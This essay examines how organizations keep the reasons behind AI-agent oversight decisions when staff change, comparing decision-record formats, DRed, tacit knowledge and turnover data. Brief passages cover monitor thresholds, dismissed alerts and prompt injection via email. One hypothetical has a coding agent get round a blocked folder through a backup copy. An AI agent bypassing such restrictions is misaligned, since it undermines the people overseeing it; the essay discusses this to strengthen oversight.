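# Preserving the Reasons Behind AI Oversight Decisions When Staff Change

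## What an oversight decision is and what is lost when its makers leave

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, with limited step-by-step direction from a person. Organizations that use agents need people to decide what each agent may access, which warnings about it deserve attention and which risks are worth taking. These decisions often remain in effect after the people who made them leave. For example, an engineer may change jobs and leave behind a setting that nobody on the team can explain a few years later. Engineers and management scholars have worked for decades on how to preserve the reasons for decisions. The problem is newer in the oversight of AI agents, and much of the evidence comes from neighboring fields.

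An oversight decision is a human judgment that permits, limits, exempts, monitors or stops an AI agent, or that accepts a risk from it. Here are five kinds, each with an example. All the examples except the deny list are hypothetical.

- Granting or withholding a permission. An engineering manager interviewed by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, keeps a "deny list" of things that the agent must never delete.
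- Exempting a system from a safeguard. A team lets one agent run outside the sandbox, the sealed-off environment where its other agents work, because that agent has to reach a license server.
- Dismissing a monitoring alert. A monitor flags a software-testing agent for opening a file of passwords, and an analyst marks the alert as a false alarm.
- Setting a threshold. A monitoring program gives every agent action a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the team picks 80 as the score at which the program wakes someone up.
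- Accepting a risk at deployment. A product manager launches a customer-service agent knowing that hidden instructions in an email might trick it, on the ground that it can refund at most $50.

### The decision, the log and the rationale

In the dismissed-alert example, the testing agent opens a file called credentials.txt every night, and each time the monitor raises an alert. One morning an analyst investigates the alert and sets the monitor to stop raising it. The analyst's work could lead to three different written records.

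| Piece of writing | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Log | 02:14:07, testing agent opened credentials.txt. 02:14:08, monitor raised alert 5531. 09:31:50, analyst closed alert 5531 and switched off alerts for this agent on this file. |
| Decision | The testing agent may open credentials.txt without setting off an alert. |
| Rationale | The nightly alert was burying more serious ones. The file holds only dummy passwords for a test server; the analyst checked. Moving the file would also have worked, but would have broken two other tools. Known weakness: nothing stops a colleague from adding a real password. |

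A log records what happened and when. It need not include why, and this one doesn't. The rationale is the reasons for the decision: the problem, the options rejected, the evidence, the premises and the known weaknesses. A premise is a statement that must be true for the rationale to support the decision. Here, the premise is that the file contains only dummy passwords. If someone adds a real password, the rationale no longer supports the decision, but the monitor still ignores the file. A decision record is a document that states one decision and its rationale.

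A fuller log would narrow the gap. It might record that the analyst had the file open for a minute before closing the alert, and a reader could make a decent guess from that. But the analyst never moved the file, so there was no event to log for the option they rejected.

### How developers oversee agents in practice

Real oversight is much less tidy than the example. Dhanorkar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week or more. The researchers defined an agent as a system that uses tools to plan and act on its own toward a user's goal, which excluded programs that only autocomplete code.

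The researchers found four forms of oversight work. In a priori control, developers set limits and write standing instructions before handing over a task. In co-planning, they draft a plan with the agent and break the job into small pieces. The developers seldom did real-time monitoring, which means watching the agent work and interrupting it, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning while it ran. They talked most about post hoc review, which means checking and correcting finished output.

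Standing decisions accumulate in a priori control. The researchers found that the limits a developer sets depend on the failures that developer has already met or can imagine. An entry on a deny list may well exist because of a failure two years ago, but the list doesn't record that reason. One developer described the agent's file of base instructions as "the most important asset" and said the team constantly maintains and improves it. Another developer used agents that a different team had integrated and, as far as this developer knew, had also chosen the model for. This developer was overseeing an agent without access to the reasons behind its setup, even though nobody had resigned.

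The developers relied on shortcuts to review output. They skimmed, treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and took passing tests as proof that the code was right. In unfamiliar territory they tended to trust the agent, like the developer who shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier ("I'm not a judge of Go, but it works"). Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to the volume of work, which seems fair. But they mean that the true rationale for some approvals is that the tests passed and the code looked fine. Few people will enjoy writing a record that gives only that reason, but it would show a successor how little checking lay behind the approval.

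Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small jobs that often took a minute or less. The interview guide also has no question about handing a setup over to someone else. The study is good evidence of where oversight decisions arise, but it doesn't provide any on how long the reasons for them last.

### Where an organization keeps what it knows

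Organizational memory is what an organization retains from its past, in people, routines, structures and files, and can use in present decisions. Most later work starts from a 1991 article by the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson. *Understanding Organizational Memory* (Jasimuddin, Connell and Klein, 2008) describes that article as generally recognized to be the first integrative framework on the subject.

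Walsh and Ungson distinguished acquisition, retention and retrieval in organizational memory. Acquisition happens each time an organization makes a decision and evaluates the consequences. According to *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories*, a summary by the software vendor Helpjuice, the stored information covers what prompted the decision and how the organization responded. In the example, these are the nightly alert and the order to ignore it. Records of both can survive for years without the reasons for the order.

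*How do organizations remember?* (Fiedler and Welpe, 2010) describes five places where organizations retain memory. Individuals have their own recollections, such as the analyst's memory of opening the file. Culture is the way members think and feel about problems, such as a team's general belief that the testing agent is harmless. "Transformations" are the routines that turn inputs into outputs, such as the procedure for sorting each morning's alerts. Structure includes the division of roles, so the authority to switch off an alert belongs to a post rather than to the person who fills it. Ecology is the physical workplace, including who sits close enough to the analyst to overhear. Walsh and Ungson also counted archives outside the organization, including former employees. The scheme has no separate place for internal files and databases, even though a decision record would be kept there.

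A note explaining a past decision is useful only if people retrieve and read it. Walsh and Ungson defined organizational memory as "stored information from an organization's history" that people can bring to bear on present decisions.

The framework is more a description than a tested theory. Walsh and Ungson cited no quantitative study of organizational memory, and Fiedler and Welpe later found that little had changed. Scholars have even disputed whether a company's "memory" is more than a metaphor. In one of the early tests, Fiedler and Welpe surveyed 122 people at firms with several units in German-speaking Europe. They found that standardized procedures were linked to organizational memory only through codification, meaning that people wrote knowledge down and stored it where others could use it. This result mildly favors writing knowledge down, but it concerns company knowledge in general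 and may not hold for the reasons behind a particular decision.

When someone resigns, the organization loses outright what that person remembers, which is one of the five stores. The loss is easy to miss because routines, roles and office layout stay. The sorting procedure still skips the alert and somebody still fills the analyst's post, so the decision remains in effect without its reason. Culture fades more slowly, as the people who shared it leave one by one. The person who resigned becomes an outside archive, whom former colleagues can phone if the new employer and the old contract allow it.

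### How often people leave AI developers

There is no reliable public figure for turnover among people who oversee agents. The only proxies are a few figures from outside firms, which cover AI developers' staff more generally.

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, measured the share of employees still at a company two years after joining. It was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These employees joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so the numbers are already old. A constant annual rate would mean that about 11% of those remaining left Anthropic each year and about 18% left OpenAI. After five years at those rates, 57% of the Anthropic group would remain and 37% of the OpenAI group.

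More recent data come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 22 such people in 2025 for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. A company that hires fast enough can lose many people and still have a high ratio, so these figures are not turnover rates, but Zeki's growth figures allow a rough conversion. OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year, and 5.7 arrivals per departure means a net gain of 4.7 people for each departure, so yearly departures come to 0.97 ÷ 4.7, or about 21% of the staff at the start of the year. The same calculation for Anthropic, with 152% growth, gives 7%. Because the growth rates are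 averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025, these estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

Even if nobody leaves, growth shrinks the share of people who witnessed a given decision. In a group that doubles every year, half the people joined within the past year.

The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, named 29 authors, 13 of whom have left the company, Nolan reported. DeepMind has also moved most of the original authors to other projects. A transfer can leave a team without the reasons for its decisions, much as a resignation does, although someone who has changed projects is easier to ask than someone who now works for a competitor. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

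Zeki leaves out managers and executives, who often have the authority to accept a risk. They also leave or change roles. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, handed day-to-day control of the lab to a colleague. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), four co-founders left the startup Thinking Machines within a year.

### How reasons decay

A rationale can also lose its usefulness while it sits in a file. This is decay, and it takes three forms.

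Sometimes nobody can find the rationale, because the analyst explained it in a chat thread and the new analyst doesn't know the thread exists or has no alert number to search for. Sometimes people find the rationale but can't understand it. A note that reads "Same as the March thing, fine to ignore" was clear to the four people who dealt with what happened in March, but not to their successors. Sometimes the rationale is easy to find and well written but no longer true, because a colleague has since put a live password into credentials.txt.

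Better search helps people find a lost note, and better writing helps them understand a cryptic one. Neither corrects a false premise, and a clear, well-filed note may make matters worse by reassuring whoever reads it. A premise can also fail while the analyst still works there, though an analyst who remembers why the file was safe has some chance of noticing.

A successor also needs past decisions to be legible and contestable. A decision is legible if a competent person who was not there can understand it from the record. It is contestable if someone must answer a challenge to it and the challenge can change the decision. Suppose the new analyst reads and understands the full rationale, and concludes that moving the file would have been the better choice. If nobody owes her a reply, the decision is legible but she cannot contest it. The law may require a company to keep the record without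 requiring anyone to answer her challenge.

### Three views on keeping the reasons

One view is that people should write down their reasons when they make a decision, while they still know which options they rejected. A rival view is that organizations should rely on people and routines, with colleagues overlapping in the job and reviewing one another's work, because most of the judgment they pass on this way can't be written down. The newest view is that organizations should log everything and let AI recover the reasons when somebody needs them. This is plausible, since one developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed was already using agents to catch up on code changes after paternity leave.

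These views part on four questions:

1. Do successors look for reasons, and do the records answer them? Writing is wasted effort if the next person never looks, or looks and finds an answer to some other question.
2. Which formats do people read and use again? A full argument takes time to write, and a one-line note may omit the rejected option that a successor most needs to know about.
3. How can anyone tell that a recorded reason has expired? A colleague might spot the live password in the file, but a written note stays the same whatever happens to the file.
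4. Can a successor or an outsider challenge the decision from the record? An outsider can read a document but can't absorb a team's habits, and an AI's reconstruction may be a plausible reason that the analyst never had.

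## The case for writing the reasons down when the decision is made

A person who has just made a decision knows more about its reasons than anyone will know later. On the morning the analyst switched off the credentials.txt alert, they knew why they hadn't moved the file instead. A year later they might remember only that the file was harmless. People who favor written records argue that reasons are easiest to write down when the decision is made, because the writer doesn't have to reconstruct them.

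People start forgetting the reasons for a decision well before they leave the job. In 1993 a team led by the engineer Ken Wallace ran experiments on how designers make decisions. The designers frequently overlooked or forgot arguments they had already dealt with and went back over the same steps, according to *DRed*, a statement the University of Cambridge submitted to a British assessment of research. If designers lose track of their own arguments in the middle of a job, they are unlikely to remember them well when a successor phones three years later.

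The case for writing reasons down is strongest for rejected options, because a log doesn't show ideas that nobody acted on. Dutoit, McCall and colleagues point out in *Rationale Management in Software Engineering* that features which look wrong to a newcomer are often the product of painful trial and error in which all the obvious approaches failed. Without a record, the newcomer may repeat those failures.

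A rejected option can also become the right one. In *Negotiating the Construction of Organisational Memory Using Hypermedia Argument Spaces*, Buckingham Shum (1996) imagines a team that rejects several ideas in June, faces a changed situation in September, and finds from its notes that some of those ideas would now work. The same could happen with the analyst's decision. Once the team retires the two tools that depend on the location of credentials.txt, moving the file becomes the better fix, but only someone who knows it was once an option will think of it.

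### One decision in four formats

Researchers and programmers have been designing formats for such records since about 1970. The formats differ mainly in how much sorting the writer has to do. This section compares four of them using a small invented decision.

A town library has public computers where readers log in to renew loans and reserve books. One reader walked away without logging out, and the next person at the keyboard cancelled her reservations. The library's programmer then set the computers to log a reader out after two minutes without a keystroke. She had considered a ten-minute limit, which would have given slow typists more time, but the next person usually sits down about five minutes after the last one leaves. She had also considered asking for a library card before each change, which would have been safest, but the computers have no card scanners.

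The Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), which Kunz and Rittel published in 1970, is a way of laying out an argument, not a piece of software. The writer states a question (the issue), lists possible answers (positions), and gives arguments for and against each one. The chosen answer is called the resolution.

- Issue: How should the computers protect a reader who walks away without logging out?
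- Position A: Log the reader out after two minutes.
  - For: The next person rarely sits down that soon.
  - Against: Slow typists will lose half-filled forms.
- Position B: Log the reader out after ten minutes.
  - For: Almost nobody will lose a form.
  - Against: The next person usually arrives first.
- Position C: Ask for a library card before each change.
  - For: A stranger can't change anything, however soon they sit down.
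  - Against: The computers have no card scanners.
- Resolution: Position A.

This is an argument map, a diagram or linked text that ties a question to its options and to the arguments for and against each. People can attach further arguments to those arguments and add new issues that come up in the discussion, such as how to save a half-filled form. Rittel's own maps typically covered 30 to 50 issues per project.

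Rittel thought that planning problems had no right answers, only better and worse ones, and that judging between them depended on people's values. Branham, Harrison and McCrickard describe IBIS in *Making Design Rationale Matter* as an attempt to make planning more democratic. Kunz and Rittel hoped that it would "assist in generating dispute" as well as document the state of a discussion. Its first users were the people having the argument, and their successors would use it later, if at all.

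In the Questions, Options and Criteria (QOC) format, the writer lists the criteria a good answer should meet and records how well each option meets each one.

| Option | Protects the absent reader | Spares slow typists | Works on the present computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-minute limit | + | − | + |
| Ten-minute limit | − | + | + |
| Card before each change | + | + | − |

Every option fails one test, so the grid doesn't explain the choice. The programmer would have to add an argument, which QOC allows. The argument would be that losing a reservation is worse than losing a form, because a reader can fill in the form again but may wait weeks for the book.

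Dutoit and colleagues describe QOC as a format for reconstructing the reasons after a decision, while IBIS can capture an argument as it happens, though people have also used it to tidy up afterward. A QOC grid may therefore be neater than an IBIS map but lose some of the freshness that is the main reason to write early. QOC also suits some work badly. Buckingham Shum (1995) found that laying out competing options was inappropriate when designers were developing a single complex option in depth. The same is probably true of some oversight decisions. For example, a team that gives an agent slightly wider access every month may never have a list of alternatives to compare.

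Neither format has the writer mark a premise as a premise. The Decision Representation Language, a more elaborate relative, has a link for recording that one claim presupposes another. The programmer could use it to link the case for two minutes to the claim that the next person takes about five minutes to arrive. But the writer then has more kinds of element and link to sort through.

An architecture decision record (ADR) is a short text file, kept with the software, with a few standard headings. Michael Nygard popularized the format in 2011.

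- Title: Log out idle library computers after two minutes.
- Status: Accepted.
- Context: Readers leave without logging out, and a stranger recently cancelled a reader's reservations. The next person usually sits down about five minutes later.
- Decision: We will log a reader out after two minutes without a keystroke.
- Consequences: Strangers will rarely find an open session. Slow typists will lose half-filled forms.

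This is much easier to write and read than the map, but it leaves out the ten-minute limit and the card scanners. A careful writer could mention them under "Context", but no heading is specifically for them. *Context Matters* (Gupta, Feitosa and Dhar, 2026) gives an example in which a team adopts a testing tool called Jest. The example lists Jest's strengths but no alternatives, so a successor couldn't tell from it whether the team had considered another tool.

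**Lore.** Most programmers track changes to their code with a program called git. Each saved change is a commit, and the programmer attaches a message to it. Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, proposes putting the reasons in that message, as labeled lines that both people and software can search. The library programmer's message might read:

```
Stop strangers from using a reader's open session

Readers often leave without logging out. The next person
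usually sits down about five minutes later.

Constraint: Computers have no card scanners
Rejected: Ten-minute limit | next person arrives first
Rejected: Card before each change | no card scanners
Confidence: medium
Directive: Do not raise the limit without checking how soon
  the next person sits down
Not-tested: Readers who use screen magnifiers
```

The first line gives the purpose of the change, while most commit messages only describe the change itself. All the labels are optional. Unlike the ADR, Lore has a label for rejected options. It also has one for whatever the programmer didn't check.

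Stetsenko favors the commit message mainly because git stores it permanently with the change it explains, whereas developers have to maintain a separate ADR file by hand and often don't. This keeps the reasons from being lost, but they can still stop being true. If the library buys card scanners next year, the old message will still list their absence as a constraint. Stetsenko's proposed remedy is a command that flags constraints that may be out of date. Lore also covers only decisions that change a tracked file. If a monitoring team keeps its alert threshold of 80 in such a file, it can record the reasons for 80 in the commit message, but a product manager who accepts the risk of a $50 refund may not change any file.

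Lore is a proposal without test results. Stetsenko suggests a trial in which two teams work on the same project for six months, one with Lore and one with ordinary messages, and researchers count how often each team proposes an approach that it has already rejected. This is a good measure and would suit the other formats too.

### What happened to the first argument maps

In the mid-1980s the software researcher Jeffrey Conklin came across Rittel's work and adapted it for software design as gIBIS ("graphical IBIS"), a program in which a team debates by adding linked boxes to a shared diagram. Conklin and Burgess-Yakemovic reported on a trial at the computer company NCR. *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, 2005) calls the trial a "limited success". Conklin co-wrote that paper, so the judgment is partly his own.

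Encouraged, Conklin and colleagues launched a commercial version, QuestMap, in the early 1990s. A few organizations used it seriously for long periods, but it didn't sell well enough to survive. Dutoit and colleagues, citing Conklin and Burgess-Yakemovic, say more generally that where design rationale has worked, it has often depended on a champion, an enthusiast who keeps everyone else using it, and that most projects don't have one. This is a weakness in a method meant to protect against staff turnover, because the champion can resign too.

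Part of the trouble is that mapping an argument is hard work. In a study of software designers learning QOC on paper, Buckingham Shum identified four mental tasks that beginners have to do at once. Suppose a librarian remarks, "Two minutes is brutal for my dad, and anyway we should just buy scanners." While the meeting continues, the person drawing the map has to separate the two ideas, decide that one is an objection and the other an option, give each a short label, and link each to the right place.

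The software could make this worse. QuestMap showed each idea as an icon with a one-line label and hid the full text, so the writer had to summarize every argument in five or six words. Bracewell and Wallace (2003), in *A Tool for Capturing Design Rationale*, considered this an intolerable burden for designers. They write that the accepted view by then was that IBIS had seemed a good idea but did not work well in practice.

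### Grudin's objection

Jonathan Grudin, a researcher on software for groups, argued that collaborative systems tend to fail when the people who do the work are not the people who benefit from it. Decision records are a clear example, because the analyst spends time writing a record that saves time for a stranger, perhaps three years later. Buckingham Shum and colleagues largely agree, writing that no designer can be expected to do such work for "a possibly unknown person at an unknown point in the future".

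The objection is that the analyst does the writing while successors get the benefit, and it can hold even when the records are worth having. Suppose a record takes 15 minutes to write and successors end up needing one in twenty. The team then spends five hours writing for each record that somebody uses. That is worthwhile if each use saves more than five hours, which is plausible for a question like why one agent runs outside the sandbox. But the analyst still loses 15 minutes each time, and on a busy morning will skip the record.

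Grudin also doubted that recording reasons always benefits the organization. He noted that in mass-market software, most products fail commercially and up to 90% of projects are never finished. A record of reasons is no use to a project that fails, and the effort of keeping one could make failure more likely. He found stronger incentives to keep a record where a company builds software for its own use. Overseeing agents that a company runs itself looks closer to that case, since people have to live with the decisions for as long as the agent is running.

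Recording reasons takes time, and Dutoit and colleagues add that designers may not want their bosses or the public to know the real reasons for a decision, and may fear lawsuits. These concerns seem especially relevant to accepted risks. If a product manager writes that hidden instructions in an email might trick the customer-service agent, anyone the agent later harms could use that record in court. I expect managers to describe such risks too vaguely for their successors to use.

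Writing reasons down at the moment of decision may also do harm. The theorist Donald Schön described design as an alternation between skilled, intuitive action and deliberate reflection. According to Dutoit and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues drew on this to argue that making designers spell out their arguments during the intuitive part disrupts their thinking. If that's right, the time to write is the next natural pause, such as when the analyst closes the alert, not while they are still working out what the testing agent is doing.

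Supporters of argument maps have two main replies. Buckingham Shum and colleagues aim for "value now, value later" by having a trained person draw the map during a meeting, so that participants can see that somebody has heard their view and can work from a shared picture of the problem. The record is then a by-product of a better meeting, though the team needs someone with the skill to draw it. The other reply is to reduce the writing. Where similar decisions recur, a team can keep a list of the usual questions, options and arguments, and each writer adds only what is different this time. Dismissed alerts look well suited to this, but it won't help with decisions about the first agent of its kind.

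### DRed at Rolls-Royce

The best test of Grudin's objection is DRed, the Design Rationale editor. It descends from IBIS and also records issues, answers and arguments, but engineers adopted it anyway.

Bracewell and Wallace developed it at Cambridge with the aerospace companies Rolls-Royce and BAE SYSTEMS. Rolls-Royce designers already had to explain their work in a Design Definition Report and, at the end of a project, a loosely organized paper folder. The researchers redrew some of these reports as IBIS-like maps, which they and their industrial partners found quicker to understand than the originals. Designers began asking to try the method.

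Bracewell wrote the software and had a first version ready in less than a month. Six designers at Rolls-Royce and one at BAE SYSTEMS used it in their daily work, and he issued seven more versions over the next eight months in response to their suggestions. Several features dealt directly with the failings of QuestMap:

- Each box grows to fit its text, so the writer doesn't have to compress an argument into a label.
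- A printed map shows everything, and an engineer can paste it into a report or put it up in a review meeting.
- Every element has a visible status. When a designer changes one, arrows lead from it to the other elements that the designer should now reconsider.
- Links can "tunnel" from one file to another, which lets a large argument spread over many charts. The largest, by the university's account, covered 190.

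If an analyst had mapped the credentials.txt decision this way and later changed the status of "the file holds only dummy passwords", the arrow would lead to the switched-off alert, though somebody would still have to notice the live password first.

Early users told the researchers that recording their reasons gave structure to their thinking. *DRed and Design Folders* (Bracewell, Ahmed and Wallace, 2004) describes designers as "surprisingly willing" to use the tool, DRed, including to present results to customers. After several years of use, Wallace's team and Rolls-Royce staff concluded that it helped designers clarify their thinking, manage their tasks and communicate in meetings, and that it reduced the need for written reports. All of these benefits go to the writer or the writer's present colleagues. DRed also replaced part of a chore that designers already had, so it added less work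 overall than the time spent drawing maps would suggest.

In October 2008 Rolls-Royce issued a design manual for the Trent XWB, the engine for the Airbus A350, that recommended DRed for 19 of the 33 steps in its design process. In 2009 the company added that process to the engineering system that all its engineers follow. It had about 14,500 engineers by 2013. Graduate trainees learned DRed during their induction.

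The department that investigates engine incidents made DRed its standard tool. After a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power and crash-landed at Heathrow in January 2008, engineers from several organizations spent a year ruling out causes on a growing network of DRed charts, which they printed and displayed at meetings. They ended with a single testable hypothesis. The charts were useful to the engineers every week as they drew them, whether or not anyone opened them afterward.

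Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in DRed. The University of Cambridge wrote its statement to demonstrate the impact of its research, and the researchers who evaluated the tool had also built it. A recommendation in a manual doesn't show how many engineers followed it or how good their maps were. In 2003 Bracewell and Wallace planned to count how many issues and arguments designers recorded per hour with DRed and with the old reports, but their early conclusions rested on informal feedback. Still, a company doesn't normally keep a tool in the design process for a major engine for years if its engineers refuse to use it.

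DRed therefore supports Grudin's principle more than it refutes it, because engineers did the work when it benefited them immediately. But it is evidence against the conclusion that nobody will ever keep an argument map. It also suggests how a tool can stop depending on champions. DRed had champions, including Rolls-Royce's Chief Designer, but the manual and the training made using it part of the job for people who had never met one. Wallace retired in 2007, a year before the manual came out.

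### Why so many ADR collections stay small

Open-source projects that use ADRs often have only a few, even though an ADR takes far less effort than a DRed chart. Buchgeher and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 921 repositories, or project folders, with at least one ADR. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* that roughly half contained between one and five records. Gupta and colleagues give the cutoff as fewer than five and take this as a sign that many teams tried the format and gave up. After cleaning the same collection down to 750 repositories, they found an average of about six records in each, with fewer than 2% of repositories having more than 25.

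A small collection of records doesn't prove that a team gave up, because ADRs are for decisions about a system's overall structure, and a small program may need only three. The sample also leaves out every project that never wrote a record, so it doesn't measure how common the practice is overall. Buchgeher and colleagues judged adoption to be low but rising. They also found that teams that kept up their records usually shared the work rather than leaving it to one architect.

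Files also go missing. In 2025, Su and colleagues returned to a subset of the projects and looked for 1,235 ADR files that the original researchers had listed by January 2022. They found only 980 in the same place, so developers had moved, renamed or deleted about a fifth of the files in under four years. Any link to a moved file's old address will fail, though the file itself may be easy to find again.

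Gupta and colleagues blame incentives, in terms very close to Grudin's: the architect has to write the record immediately, and future maintainers get most of the benefit. The contrast with DRed fits that explanation. DRed took more work but lasted where it helped the writer, while the easier format often stalled where it didn't. But Rolls-Royce builds engines whose failure can kill people, and it can tell its staff how to work, whereas many open-source projects rely on volunteers and have no such authority. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the writer's benefit from the effect of management.

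Oversight decisions include both kinds. Several people may argue for weeks about whether to deploy a customer-service agent, and a map could help them find the weak point in the argument before launch. A map wouldn't help an analyst who dismisses an alert in two minutes, and an ADR wouldn't help much.

For such small decisions, Stetsenko proposes having AI write the record. A coding agent already has the context of its own change, he argues, so it can draft the record and leave a person only to review it. He concedes that people may approve poor records without reading them properly, which is likely given the shortcuts that developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues they take when reviewing agents' output. Oversight decisions are harder still because a person makes them, and the testing agent has no access to the analyst's reasons for trusting it with credentials.txt. A tool could instead show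 the analyst a single question when they close the alert, "What else did you consider?" An answer such as "Could move the file, but it breaks two tools" takes about ten seconds to type.

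## The case for keeping the reasons alive in people and routines

The analyst's reason for not moving credentials.txt fits in a sentence, but many oversight judgments are harder to explain. Suppose a coding agent can't open a folder, finds a copy of the file it needs in a backup, and carries on, and a monitor flags this. The agent may have sensibly solved a routine problem, or it may have got around a deliberate restriction. An experienced reviewer checks whether the agent mentioned the detour in its summary, whether the block looks deliberate, and how the case compares with others from the past year. The reviewer could list those considerations, but would find it much harder to write down how much each should count in the next case, which will differ in some way the reviewer didn't foresee.

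People who hold this view conclude that an organization should invest mainly in its reviewers and have experienced ones teach newcomers on live cases. They argue that a record does little for a reader who lacks the judgment to apply it, not that records are useless.

### Why engineers ask a colleague first

Ken Wallace, whose team developed DRed, told a seminar in Cambridge that engineers seldom look for information in documents. According to Shelley's *Colouring the path to design success*, he said that about 90% of their information comes from colleagues and 80% from somebody's memory. Wallace's explanations included speed, context, trust and "query evolution", in which the question changes as two people talk.

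Suppose the new analyst asks why nobody gets an alert about credentials.txt. A colleague tells her that the passwords in it are dummies. She asks whether the same is true of the file next to it, and the colleague says that those passwords are real and the testing agent shouldn't be reading them at all. A decision record for credentials.txt would have contained only the first answer, not the warning about the second file, which she didn't know to ask about.

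Shelley's article doesn't name the research behind the percentages. The percentages also come from engineers whose colleagues were still around, and whose alternative was often a poorly organized folder. Wallace himself drew the opposite lesson from the figures. He asked, "What happens when they are no longer there?" and went on to promote a tool for written records.

### Judgment that designers couldn't put in a textbook

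*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the best-known argument that documents aren't enough, even in a heavily documented field. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers and studied the history of several countries' programs. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*).

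By the late 1980s, nuclear weapons designers had decades of test results and computer models with as many as a million lines of code. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* reports that they still relied on what they called judgment, a feel for what would work and which parts of a model to trust. One designer had tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed because the subject was "too dynamic". New designers took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. They learned by working beside senior designers, who reviewed their results.

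One of the designers' regular jobs was much like sorting alerts. Factories reported parts with small nicks and scratches, and the designers decided which flaws mattered. At one laboratory, they handled about 150 to 200 such reports a month for each type of weapon.

The history of nuclear weapons provides a rough test of whether documents are enough. The Soviet team decided to copy the first American bomb, using a detailed description supplied by a spy. The work took four years, slightly longer than the original project, and the team's leader said that his scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. But the Soviet Union also had to build an entire industry, so a lack of tacit knowledge can't explain the whole delay. Later programs generally had little personal contact with earlier ones, but their first tests all seem to have succeeded. MacKenzie accepts this as evidence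 against the strongest version of the argument. It seems that newcomers can rebuild lost judgment, but they have to redo much of the work.

The designers also had a motive to call their skill irreplaceable. MacKenzie warns that some of the testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and that some may have come from an elite defending its jobs. Analysts who worry that software will replace them have a similar motive. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* reports that the laboratories did train a new generation after full tests ended, using simulations and smaller experiments. Senior managers at the laboratories still said that the weapons' reliability depended on expert judgment.

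For AI oversight, it matters whether tacit knowledge can be written down. Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has recorded it, such as the analyst's reason for leaving credentials.txt where it was, and the remedy is to record it. The case for relying on people is much stronger for knowledge like the designers' feel for a scratched part, which a skilled person tried to write down and couldn't.

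### How people pass reasons on

Galan (2023), in *Knowledge loss induced by organizational member turnover*, reviews 91 empirical studies of the knowledge organizations lose when people leave and how they try to keep it. These methods differ in what they can preserve.

**Overlapping tenures.** If several people witnessed a decision, a newcomer can ask any who are still there. If only one person at OpenAI knows the reason, SignalFire's figures imply about a 63% chance that nobody there will know it after five years. The chance falls to 25% if three people know it and 10% if five do. These estimates assume that people leave independently, which would be wrong if they left together to found a startup, and that those who stay remember the reason.

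In a handover interview, someone who is leaving explains the job to a successor. This works for facts that the leaver knows are important. But a leaver with 200 past decisions can't tell which ones will cause trouble, and a successor in the first week doesn't know what to ask. A second conversation a month later would be more useful, and is easy to arrange if the leaver has only moved to another team. Galan cites a study that raised doubts about exit interviews because people who are leaving may not want to share what they know. According to another study, the loss of knowledge may be irreversible when they leave for a direct competitor, where many AI researchers go.

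A newcomer and an experienced mentor could each judge the same 20 alerts and then compare answers. The cases they disagree on are the useful ones, because the mentor has to work out what the newcomer missed. Galan reports that job shadowing and preparing staff for a role reduced the harm from turnover, while giving people broader jobs or more autonomy apparently did not.

Fast growth makes mentors scarce. Zeki's figures for OpenAI's research and engineering staff imply that a group of 100 would lose about 21 people in a year but still grow to 197. That leaves 79 veterans to teach 118 newcomers, or about 1.5 each. Anthropic's staff leave less often but its headcount grows faster, so the same calculation gives about 1.7 newcomers per veteran. These rough estimates suggest that a company can keep nearly everyone and still run short of mentors. In a group that doubles every year, at most 3% of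 the staff have been there for the five years that a weapons designer needed to become useful.

**A directory of who knows what** might include the entry "Sandbox exemptions: ask Priya." The directory takes little effort to maintain because it doesn't record any reasons, but that entry is useless once Priya leaves. It can also warn the team about relying too much on one person. If Priya is the only person listed for 30 topics, the team knows that her resignation would hurt most. Researchers have found such people by mapping who asks whom for help.

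A team might preserve the reasons for an oversight decision by retelling what led to it, such as the week an AI agent emailed 400 customers about a sale that had ended. A good telling includes what the team tried first and why that failed, so people can remember a rejected option without anyone filling in a form. People also remember events linked by cause more easily than a list of premises. However, the story lasts only as long as people have occasion to tell it.

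After the email incident, the team requires a person to approve any message to more than 50 customers. Someone who joins three years later follows this rule from the first day, without having heard about the sale. A routine can therefore outlast everyone who was there when it began, though the reason for it may be lost.

### What the turnover studies found

Most of the studies in Galan's review found that losing people does harm. They link it to lower productivity, weaker routines, broken relationships with customers and suppliers, and failed product development. Small organizations seem to suffer more, as do firms whose work is less standardized. Most of the studies also agree that losing key experts does the most damage.

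Starke, Dyck and Mauws found an exception when they studied what happened after an apparently indispensable employee suddenly fell ill. They found no support for the idea that losing such a person does greater damage, and reported gains in productivity and learning. This may be because colleagues who can no longer ask the expert have to learn the work themselves.

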